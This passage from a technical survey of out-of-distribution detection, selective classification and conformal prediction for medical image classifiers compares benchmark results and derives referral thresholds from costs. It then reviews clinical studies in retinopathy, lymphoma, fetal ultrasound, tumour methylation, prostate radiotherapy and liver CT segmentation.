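|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | Scores from the probabilities | Scores from the probabilities |
| Near OOD | Energy and maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle and far OOD | Mostly distances to class averages or decision boundaries | Mostly errors in reconstructing the features from their main directions of variation |

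Rankings also changed with the architecture in *OpenOOD v1.5*, where ASH and ReAct led on a ResNet-50 but did much worse on transformers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detection score to use without OOD data. They measured how tightly each class's training features cluster and how well the class averages line up with the last layer's weights, then used these measurements to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores. They learned the selection rule on one convolutional design and applied it to another. Compared with the strongest single fixed choice, the best score on the shortlist cut the gap to the best of all 22 by 55% to 80%. This comparison favors the shortlist because a developer would still have to pick one of the eight, though random shortlists of the same size did worse. On 47 ImageNet models, the advantage over random shortlists disappeared.

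The classifier's errors on ID images also affect the benchmark score. Krumpl and colleagues found that the softmax score separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. The benchmark counts a flag on a misclassified mole as a false alarm, although a clinic would want it flagged. This is one argument for evaluating detectors on failure detection instead.

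### Where detectors stand in 2026

Lee and Kang used their 11 ImageNet networks, which range from small older designs to large recent ones, to test detectors that need no OOD data. VarRatio did best on both near and far datasets. FPR@95 is again the share of OOD images accepted.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR@95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.772 | 73.2% | 0.852 | 53.6% |
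| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 64.0% | 0.923 | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 60.4% | 0.938 | 29.5% |

Scores vary more with the choice of network than between the last two rows of the table. VarRatio's AUROC over all five OOD datasets ranged from 0.81 on a small network designed for phones to 0.95 on a recent large one. On CIFAR-100, every detector in the comparison had an average near-OOD FPR@95 of at least 77%.

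Some other 2026 results are much better. Catalyst combined with ReAct reaches an FPR@95 of 17.0% and an AUROC of 0.962 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, averaged over four common OOD datasets. But Hassan and colleagues report only marginal gains over an earlier method when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the ID and OOD datasets, and they leave better near-OOD detection to future work.

The choice of test dataset alone can greatly change a standard detector's score. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC for ReAct of 0.96 on iNaturalist but 0.73 on SSB-hard. For the plain Mahalanobis score, it reports 0.90 on textures but 0.49 on SSB-hard, which is no better than guessing.

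Part of the near-OOD weakness could be an artefact of the many ImageNet objects in SSB-hard, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* suggests that a real weakness remains. Its OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, so they share a source with the ID images. Across 21 post-hoc detectors and eight networks, the lowest FPR@95 on this dataset was 64.4%. The dataset was the hardest tested for every network, by 7 to 18 points.

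### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

An FPR@95 of about 60% is thus a fair figure for a good current detector on near-OOD images. As with the skin detector, the share of correct flags depends on how common OOD inputs are, and benchmarks contain many of them. SSB-hard alone has 49,000 images, compared with 45,000 ID test images in *OpenOOD v1.5*. At this rate, a detector would catch 19,600 of the SSB-hard images and wrongly flag 2,250 ID images, so about 90% of its flags would be correct.

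Now suppose that a deployed classifier receives 10,000 inputs and that 1% of them are OOD. The detector and the threshold are the same.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags, about 7%, are on OOD inputs. A doctor who reviewed every flag would look at more than 12 familiar cases for each unfamiliar one. Removing the flagged inputs lowers the OOD share of the inputs the classifier labels only from 1% to 0.6%. Forty detections in 10,000 inputs are also too few to compare detection rates between small groups of patients.

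In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector misses a share $F$ of them, the proportion of correct flags at this threshold is

$$\frac{(1-F)\,\pi}{(1-F)\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

A better score has limited benefit at this threshold. Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still flag 495 familiar ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. Raising the threshold so that 99% of familiar inputs pass would cut the false alarms to 99, but it would also let more unfamiliar inputs through. AUROC does not determine which threshold to use, and the 95% in FPR@95 is a research convention that is not based on how many cases a particular clinic can review.

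## Turning a score into a decision to predict, abstain or refer

The right threshold for a clinic depends on what errors and reviews cost there. Selective classification gives a way to compare the options. A selective classifier answers when its confidence $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. In a clinic, abstaining usually means referring the patient to a doctor. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs:

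$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number answered}}{\text{number of inputs}}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number answered wrongly}}{\text{number answered}}$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

### Risk, coverage and cost

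Suppose a clinic runs the skin classifier on 1,000 patients. The table sorts them into five bands by the classifier's confidence. For each band, the last two columns show what happens if the clinic refers everyone below it.

| Confidence | Patients | Errors | Error rate in band | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 5 | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| High | 250 | 10 | 4% | 75% | 2.0% |
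| Medium | 150 | 15 | 10% | 90% | 3.3% |
| Low | 70 | 21 | 30% | 97% | 5.3% |
| Very low | 30 | 15 | 50% | 100% | 6.6% |

The usual rule for choosing a point on this curve goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. It refers a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a referral:

$$p_{\text{err}}(x)\, c_{\text{err}} > c_{\text{ref}}$$

If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral, the clinic should refer patients whose chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 5%. These are the 250 patients in the bottom three bands. If each referral counts as one unit of loss and the doctor never errs, the total loss is 250 + 15 × 20 = 550. The total would be 700 if the clinic referred only the bottom two bands, 600 if it referred the bottom four, and 1,320 if it referred nobody. Doctors do err, and if they misdiagnose 3% of referred patients, the threshold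 for referral rises from 5% to 8%.

If the dermatologists can see only 100 of these patients, the clinic should refer the bottom two bands and accept a cost of 700. One more appointment would save 1 unit, because it would go to a medium-confidence patient with an expected error cost of 2. A manager can compare that saving with the price of extra staff.

When some errors are worse than others, referrals should be ranked by expected harm rather than by confidence alone. Suppose a missed melanoma is given a harm score of 200 and a mix-up between two harmless conditions a score of 5. A patient with a 2% chance of a missed melanoma has an expected harm of 4, and a patient with a 30% chance of a mix-up between the harmless conditions has an expected harm of 1.5. If only one appointment is available, the first patient should get it, although the classifier is far more likely to be wrong about the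 second.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a clinic can set its coverage or maximum risk without calibrated probabilities. It can find the threshold on labelled validation images, as long as the confidence scores rank cases well. It needs calibrated probabilities when costs differ between patients, because the decision rule then multiplies each patient's probability by a different cost.

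Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all coverages. A lower AURC is better, and the table above gives about 0.018. Nearly 30% of that area comes from coverages below 50%, where the clinic would refer most of its patients. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a narrower range of coverages may suit some uses better.

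### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An OOD score can serve as a selective classifier's confidence score, but it ranks cases by how unfamiliar they are rather than by how likely the classifier is to be wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it rejects the classifier's errors. It calls an input out-of-model-scope if the classifier gets it wrong, whatever distribution the input came from.

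Brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 illustrate the difference between detecting OOD inputs and detecting classification errors. The classifier's accuracy was 94% on the originals, 80% at twice the brightness, 55% at three times and 38% at four times. No brightness level clearly marks where the images become OOD. The classifier still recognised one cat at four times the brightness, so flagging that image as OOD would have discarded a correct answer. It also misclassified an unaltered frog image as a ship, an error that a perfect OOD detector would have accepted.

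Guérin and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating a perfect OOD detector with the true ID and OOD labels. They used three familiar datasets, with two networks for each, and paired every dataset with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. This gave 54 scenarios.

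On the sets with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios. On altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% figure makes the detector look better than it would in use, because the test sets contain so many OOD images. A classifier that is 93% accurate on familiar images makes 700 errors on 10,000 of them. If it also receives 10,000 images from new classes, it gets all of those wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, the classifier makes 693 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones, and the same detector catches 13% of the errors.

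Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios, and the monitors ranked differently at catching OOD inputs than at catching errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs. For the other monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the best threshold for each test, which a clinic could not do.

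The focus on errors also suggests improving the monitor by fitting it only to training images that the classifier gets right. Developers normally use all of them. The misclassified images may be few (127 of 50,000 for one CIFAR-10 network), but they are often outliers that stretch the monitor's boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision-based aircraft landing, makes the same distinction and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

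### Which scores catch errors best

Researchers often grade failure detection by AUROC, which measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that this can reward a worse classifier. For example, one classifier might make 50 errors, which its confidence separates from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80. Another makes the same 50 errors plus 50 more that all get the lowest confidence. Its AUROC is 0.90, although it makes twice as many errors. AURC avoids this problem because the extra errors raise the risk at high coverage.

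Failure-detection AUROC and AURC can rank published methods differently. ConfidNet trains an additional module to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, it had a better failure-detection AUROC than the softmax score averaged over dropout passes, but dropout had the better AURC and also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields on six image datasets. Their tests included familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes, images from new hospitals or locations, and new classes. The table shows AURC in thousandths for a vision transformer.

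| Test images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes of known classes | 70 | 86 | 158 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 63 | 61 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |

No published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. A softmax baseline was always the best score or close to it, except on new classes. This fits the earlier example of the doubtful mole, which only the softmax score clearly flagged. Scores designed for OOD detection did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

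Jaeger and colleagues also found no clear sign that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, worked better than expected entropy under distribution shift. A clinic that wants to catch errors therefore has little reason to replace the softmax score with a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Rounding can make the softmax score fail. A very confident network produces many probabilities that the computer rounds to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against one another. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of a transformer's results on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the failure-detection AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network. In some published comparisons, other methods may therefore have beaten a softmax baseline that rounding had weakened.

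### Two scores and two thresholds

For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, in order to concentrate on the new ones. A deployed classifier has to deal with both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, test them together and give each problem its own score. The classifier answers only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds:

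$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

Here a high OOD score means a familiar input. An accepted image from a new class counts as an error, just like an accepted misdiagnosis. DS-AURC (DS stands for "double scoring") is the area under the risk-coverage curve when the developer uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. DS-F1 measures performance at the best single pair of thresholds by combining precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correct, with recall, the share of all familiar inputs that the classifier accepts and gets right.

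The table gives DS-AURC in thousandths for a transformer trained on ImageNet, with the softmax as the confidence score.

| OOD score added to the softmax | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 241 | 98 |
| ReAct | 239 | 93 |
| Nearest neighbour | 229 | 79 |
| Mahalanobis | 226 | 77 |

Adding the Mahalanobis score cut the area by 21% for far-OOD images but only 6% for near-OOD ones. Part of the consistent advantage of two scores, which Li, Sha and colleagues present as a finding, follows from the definition. Two thresholds can always match a single one if the second is set so low that everything passes. The measures are also calculated with the best thresholds, chosen using the test labels, so they give an upper limit on what a developer could achieve.

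In an experiment closer to real use, they chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Scores used | Thresholds from validation | Best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Adding the second score still improved the result by 1.6 points over the softmax alone, but choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD image lowered it by 5.9 points. The best softmax threshold fell from 0.93 in validation to 0.37 in the test, and no one could have predicted this drop from the validation data.

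### Combining both reasons to refer

Separate thresholds also treat some cases badly even when the developer sets them well. An image from a new class is always an error, so the total probability of a wrong answer is

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = p_{\text{new}} + (1 - p_{\text{new}})\, p_{\text{err}}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the image belongs to a new class and $p_{\text{err}}$ is the probability of a mistake if it does not. With $p_{\text{new}}$ at 2% and $p_{\text{err}}$ at 4%, the total is 5.9%. A clinic with a limit of 5% should refer this patient, but two separate checks at 5% would both let the image pass.

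*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) makes a related criticism of the standard recipe, which it calls reject-or-classify. This method abstains if an image's OOD score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on familiar validation images, and otherwise classifies the image. It can reject an easy image that merely looks odd. It also assigns total confidence to every rejection, and the OOD score may be on a different scale from the logits.

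Another method turns the OOD score into an extra logit for an "unknown" class. The developer relabels the most unusual 5% of in-distribution validation images as unknown, then fits a curve that converts OOD scores into logits. A single softmax over all the classes, including "unknown", gives the final probabilities.

The textbook mole from earlier had logits of 4 for nevus, 2 for melanoma and 0 for the rest. If its unknown logit is 3, the probabilities are 62% for nevus and 23% for unknown. If the nevus logit were 8, nevus would get 99% despite the same unknown logit, so a clear match can outweigh an odd-looking photograph. The ordinary softmax gave the image that matched every class badly, with logits of −6, −8 and −10, an 80% chance of being a nevus. With an unknown logit of 0, that image would get a 99.7% probability of being unknown.

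Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report that this method outperforms reject-or-classify on a variety of ImageNet benchmarks. But it uses no OOD data, so its examples of the unknown class are all familiar images. In the skin dataset, many of the most unusual 5% of images could be vascular lesions, in which case the method would learn to treat a known but rare diagnosis as unknown.

### Conformal prediction

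Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in training. The developer computes a nonconformity score for each image, which should be high when the true label looks implausible to the classifier. A simple choice is one minus the probability of the true label:

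$$E_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

For an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration images and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The textbook mole gets the set {nevus}, and the doubtful mole gets {nevus, melanoma}. A clinic could accept sets with one diagnosis and refer all other cases.

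The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier tends to produce large sets.

The coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all patients. Coverage here means how often the prediction set contains the truth, not how often the classifier answers. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the example of a classifier that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on the rest. Its sets can reach 90% coverage while missing the right answer for everyone in the remaining 10%. Some versions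 of conformal prediction extend the guarantee to chosen groups.

The marginal guarantee also doesn't limit errors among the patients who get a single diagnosis. If 700 of 1,000 patients do, and all 100 misses fall among them, 14% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues tested a threshold rule by Geifman and El-Yaniv that accepts as many predictions as possible and is designed to keep the error rate among them below a chosen limit, with a chosen degree of confidence. On CIFAR-100, a 15% limit held on familiar images but began to fail when the images were corrupted.

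Distribution shift breaks both guarantees because new images no longer resemble the calibration images. New classes are the extreme case. A prediction set drawn from the eight skin diagnoses can never contain psoriasis, but a patient with psoriasis may still receive a set with one confident diagnosis. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 90% of the familiar images in the ISIC test set, they do so for only 68% of all its images, because a quarter belong to none of the eight classes.

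### Conformal sets after an unknown shift

Zhou and colleagues propose audited conformal prediction for a classifier trained on one population and used on another. The developer needs a small labelled sample from the new population but doesn't need to know how the two populations differ. The method uses half of this sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier is right about a given image, and the other half for calibration. The audit model's inputs can include the image, the classifier's confidence, OOD scores or disagreement within an ensemble.

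One version uses the audit model to correct the classifier's probabilities. If a tumour classifier predicts "tumour" with 99% confidence but the audit model estimates a 60% chance that the prediction is right, the corrected probabilities are 60% for tumour and 40% for normal. Standard conformal prediction then uses these probabilities, with the usual marginal guarantee for the new population.

Another version sorts patients by the audit model's estimate and guarantees coverage both above and below each of several cut-offs. These groups depend on an estimate, so the guarantee is weaker for groups defined by the classifier's true reliability. If a group makes up a share $\rho$ of patients, and the audit model puts a share $\varepsilon$ of all patients on the wrong side of the cut-off, then

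$$\text{coverage in the group} \geq 1 - \alpha - \frac{(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

Suppose the target coverage is 90% and a group of hard cases makes up 10% of patients. If the audit model misplaces 2% of all patients, the guaranteed coverage in that group falls to 68%, and if it misplaces 5%, to 35%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but the guarantee is weakest for small groups, where errors are easiest to overlook.

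Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training images and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 labelled slides from this mixture. All the methods reached the overall coverage target of 90%, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on slides where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions did better on those slides, with sets of about the same average size. Retraining the classifier on the same labels produced larger sets that did not distinguish easy slides from hard ones.

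"Unknown" therefore refers to the form of the shift. The method still assumes that future patients are exchangeable with the labelled sample, so a further change after calibration would break the guarantee. It also assumes that every patient has one of the listed diagnoses, so it does not cover patients with an unlisted one, such as psoriasis. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, especially when labels are very scarce.

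### Setting a threshold without labelled failures

Before deployment, a developer usually has no labelled failures from the clinic where the classifier will be used. Unlabelled images from that clinic are still enough to control how many cases go to reviewers. If reviewers can take 10% of cases, the developer can set the threshold so that 10% of recent images score below it and are referred. This sets the coverage, but the risk on the accepted cases remains unknown without labels.

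The developer can also use the classifier's errors on held-out familiar images as a stand-in for errors in use. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether adding other failures helps, using 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor and the same types of OOD set as Guérin and colleagues. For each type, they chose thresholds on familiar images alone, with that type added, with the other eight types added, and with all nine added.

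When the type of image change was known in advance, the best way to set the threshold was to add only examples of that type to the familiar images. When the type was unknown, using familiar images alone worked better than adding a mixture of the eight other types. The mixture contained both obvious changes that caused no error and invisible ones that did, so its scores were too spread out to set a good threshold. Generic examples of altered images are easy to collect, but adding them may make the threshold worse.

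The result also depends on what the threshold optimises. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, and in 116 of 864 experiments the chosen threshold rejected every test image. For familiar images alone they recommend the g-mean, which combines recall (the share of errors rejected) with specificity (the share of correct answers accepted):

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

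Thresholds chosen this way balanced recall and specificity better than the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers. But the g-mean doesn't account for costs or workload. In the example of 1,000 patients and 66 errors, a recall of 90% with a specificity of 60% has the same g-mean as a recall of 60% with a specificity of 90%. The first refers about 433 patients and the second about 133, so neither would suit a clinic that can review only 100. A clinic that knows its costs should use them instead of the g-mean to set the threshold.

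Once the classifier is in use, the clinic gets labels mostly for the cases that doctors review, so confident errors tend to go unnoticed. Reviewing a random sample of accepted cases would reveal some of them. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the clinic could be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted cases was below about 1%.

A threshold can become outdated when developers update the classifier, even if the patients stay the same. Guérin and colleagues define the ideal monitor for a particular network, since another network will make different mistakes. An update can also shift the scores. Suppose a clinic flags images with a negative energy below 3, and an update raises every logit by 2. The diagnoses and softmax probabilities stay the same, but an image that used to score 2 now scores 4 and passes.

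Conformal thresholds have the same weakness, because the calibration scores come from the old network. After each update, the developer has to run the calibration images through the new network and recompute the threshold. Those images must stay out of the new training set. Otherwise the network will be unusually confident about them, and the new threshold will flag too many ordinary patients. Recalibrating on familiar images restores the intended rate of false alarms, but the new network may still miss unfamiliar images that the old one caught. To check for this, the developer has to keep the failures that doctors have already found and test each new version on them.

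## Evidence from medicine, driving and aviation

Researchers have tested uncertainty-based referral on real clinical images since at least 2017. Nearly all of these tests use stored images with known answers, so they measure what flagging would have caught but not how doctors would have responded.

### Two early medical studies

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained networks on photographs from a public competition. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout. They simulated a clinic that refers the photographs with the highest uncertainty and lets the network diagnose the rest.

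The network for detecting mild or worse disease classified about 87% of 53,576 test photographs correctly. When the simulated clinic referred the 20% on which the network was most uncertain, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. By these figures, the network had misdiagnosed about one in four of the referred photographs, and about 60% of its errors were in photographs that the clinic did not refer.

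The table gives the area under the curve for diagnosing the photographs that the network kept. Messidor is a separate collection of 1,200 photographs that were not used in training.

| Test set and task | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Competition, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
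| Messidor, mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

In this study, referring up to about 30% of photographs by the entropy of the ordinary softmax gave worse results for mild disease than referring photographs at random. Jaeger and colleagues later found that softmax baselines performed best or nearly best in almost all their tests, so a clinic should test both kinds of score on its own classifier before choosing one.

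Leibig and colleagues also checked whether the uncertainty made medical sense, using patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses. A doctor would want to see these patients again. At one referral threshold, their photographs made up nearly 20% of those referred but only about 8% of those not referred.

The uncertainty score was much less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. When Leibig and colleagues gave the networks about 49,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet, the average uncertainty was higher than for retinas, but the two ranges overlapped. Dropout uncertainty is high for images near where the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" could plausibly lie. A picture of a dog far from that boundary can therefore score lower than the many retinas close to it. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's features, clearly separated the photographs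 from the retinas because it reconstructed the photographs' features poorly.

Three years later, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, used dropout to estimate a network's uncertainty on microscope slides of 378 lymph nodes. The network had to distinguish follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that can look very similar. After the most uncertain 10% of slides were removed, the network detected every remaining lymphoma with about 2% false alarms. The network's uncertainty was usually lower for lymphoma than for hyperplasia, so using a separate threshold for each diagnosis reduced the share of slides that had to be removed to reach perfect accuracy on the rest, from 36% with a shared threshold to 23%.

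They then trained a network only on slides from their own centre and tested it on slides from elsewhere, where laboratories stain tissue differently. The area under the curve fell from 1.0 on internal slides to between 0.63 and 0.69 on external ones. The same uncertainty threshold rejected at most 10% of the internal predictions and more than 50% of the external ones.

The threshold was partly successful at OOD detection, but it did not improve safety, because accuracy on the external slides that passed it was as low as on all the external slides. A laboratory using it would have sent half its cases to a pathologist and still received unreliable diagnoses for the other half. Syrykh and colleagues suggest using the score before deployment to collect slides for further training. In their experiments, training on slides from several centres solved the problem.

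### Unfamiliar scans and unlisted tumours

A more recent study of fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), compared OOD detection and abstention directly. It used 8,963 images of four standard views (abdomen, brain, femur and thorax). The researchers trained some networks to classify the view, which is the task a clinic would want, and others to classify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's weight group from the same images. They trained one network for each combination of the four tasks, eight uncertainty methods and five random starts, for a total of 160.

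The best training task for OOD detection depended on the kind of shift. With almost every uncertainty method, networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from another hospital and images from less advanced scanners in African clinics. Networks trained to identify the view were by far the best at detecting images from the original source that showed other parts of the fetus. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a network learns only the features its task requires. A network must respond to texture and noise to identify a scanner but can ignore them when identifying a femur.

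Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the view classifier should abstain. The view classifier's own uncertainty generally gave the best accuracy on the remaining images, even for the shifts that the scanner networks detected better. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may still be easy to classify. They therefore recommend judging a system by OOD detection if it is meant to signal that the data have changed and the network may need retraining, and by abstention if it is meant to refer difficult cases.

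Neither shift involves a disease missing from the classifier's list, as psoriasis was, but a study of tumour classification comes closer. Pathologists can identify many tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that differs between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on 65 classes of sarcomas (tumours of soft tissue and bone) and another on 91 classes of brain tumours. They used each collection as the OOD set for the other, after setting aside six classes that occur in both.

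Their best score uses the main direction of the training features for each class. A sample counts as unusual if its features point away from all of these directions. With the sarcoma classifier, catching 95% of the brain tumours meant flagging 7% of the familiar sarcomas. The nearest-neighbour score was almost as good, flagging 8%. When the collections were swapped, the figures were 13% and 21%. These results are far better than those for near-OOD photographs, but the two collections consist mostly of quite different tumours.

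The more realistic test used 33 clinical samples from tumour types outside the training data. A classifier in clinical use had failed to identify any of them correctly. A methylation classifier gave 14 of them a confidence above 0.9, the clinical threshold, so a check on confidence alone would have accepted those predictions. The new score separated the 33 samples from familiar sarcomas with an average AUROC of 0.976. The samples it scored as familiar came from tumour types closely related to those in the training data.

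This is some of the best evidence that an OOD score can catch serious diagnostic errors, but it has two weaknesses. Alom and colleagues chose how many methylation sites and features to use based on how well OOD detection worked, which may have inflated the results a little. The familiar samples also came from the reference collection, not the clinic that supplied the 33 failures, so the test does not show how many ordinary patients the score would flag.

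### Evidence from segmentation

Two other medical studies from 2026 concern segmentation, a related task in which a network labels every point in a scan to outline an organ. Their results may not carry over to classifiers.

In one form of prostate radiotherapy, staff adapt the treatment plan to a new magnetic resonance scan at each session while the patient lies in position, so they need outlines of the organs quickly. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (van Lente, Pluim and colleagues, 2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a segmentation network to estimate its uncertainty, with 50 passes per scan. The OOD images came from 10 healthy volunteers, scanned with settings that produce a different contrast. On these scans, the network's Dice score for the prostate, which measures overlap with an expert's outline,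 fell from 86% to 65%. Mutual information, averaged over each scan, perfectly separated the volunteers' scans from the 65 test scans of patients.

Ten scans of one kind are weak evidence that a detector is perfect. Even if the volunteers' scans were a random sample of that kind, detecting all ten would be compatible with a true detection rate of only 74%. Van Lente and colleagues also acknowledge that the volunteers differed from the patients in both anatomy and contrast. Scanners normally record their settings in the image file, so a simple check of the file might have caught the same mistake.

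Uncertainty also helped locate errors within the patients' scans. At least 70% of wrongly labelled points had a predictive entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of correctly labelled points had an entropy of 0.05 or below. The most uncertain points lay along the borders of organs, where experts also find the exact outline ambiguous. The researchers have not yet tested whether highlighting uncertain areas makes corrections faster or better.

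The liver study is stronger because it used real failures of a network that a hospital had already deployed. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, collected routine scans from 73 sites in 8 countries. The internal test set had 400 patients, and the external one had 100 from 69 sites in 7 countries. Three readers graded every outline from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of them thought it would need editing on at least 10% of the liver slices. Only 18 of the 500 outlines failed, 13 internal and 5 external.

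The researchers set each method's threshold on 400 other patients. The table shows how many failures each method caught and what share of acceptable outlines it flagged by mistake.

| Method | Internal failures caught | Internal false alarms | External failures caught | External false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |
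| Softmax with temperature | 2 of 13 | 4% | 1 of 5 | 17% |
| Ensemble | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Overlap between outlines | 11 of 13 | 23% | 5 of 5 | 24% |
| Agreement between surfaces | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

The last three methods use disagreement between the five networks that make up the deployed model. The best of them, which Bennett and colleagues introduced, compares the liver surfaces predicted by each pair of networks and measures what share of the two surfaces lies within 2 millimetres of each other. It flags a scan when the average agreement is low. The method adds little computation because the hospital already runs all five networks on every scan.

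The best method caught all 18 failures, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 85%. It did not catch significantly more failures than the other two disagreement methods, although it was significantly better on measures that also count false alarms. It would have flagged about 59 internal scans, of which 13 were failures, and about 27 external scans, of which 5 were failures. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate was nearly twice as high in the external set as in the internal one, as expected when scanners and patients change.

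Disagreement between networks worked well here, but Abe and colleagues found that it added little to a single classifier's own uncertainty. The difference may come from the task, since an outline has thousands of points at which networks can disagree, while a classifier for eight skin diagnoses gives only eight probabilities. The most common failure here was an outline that missed part of an enlarged left lobe, and five networks can each be confident while drawing that border in different places.

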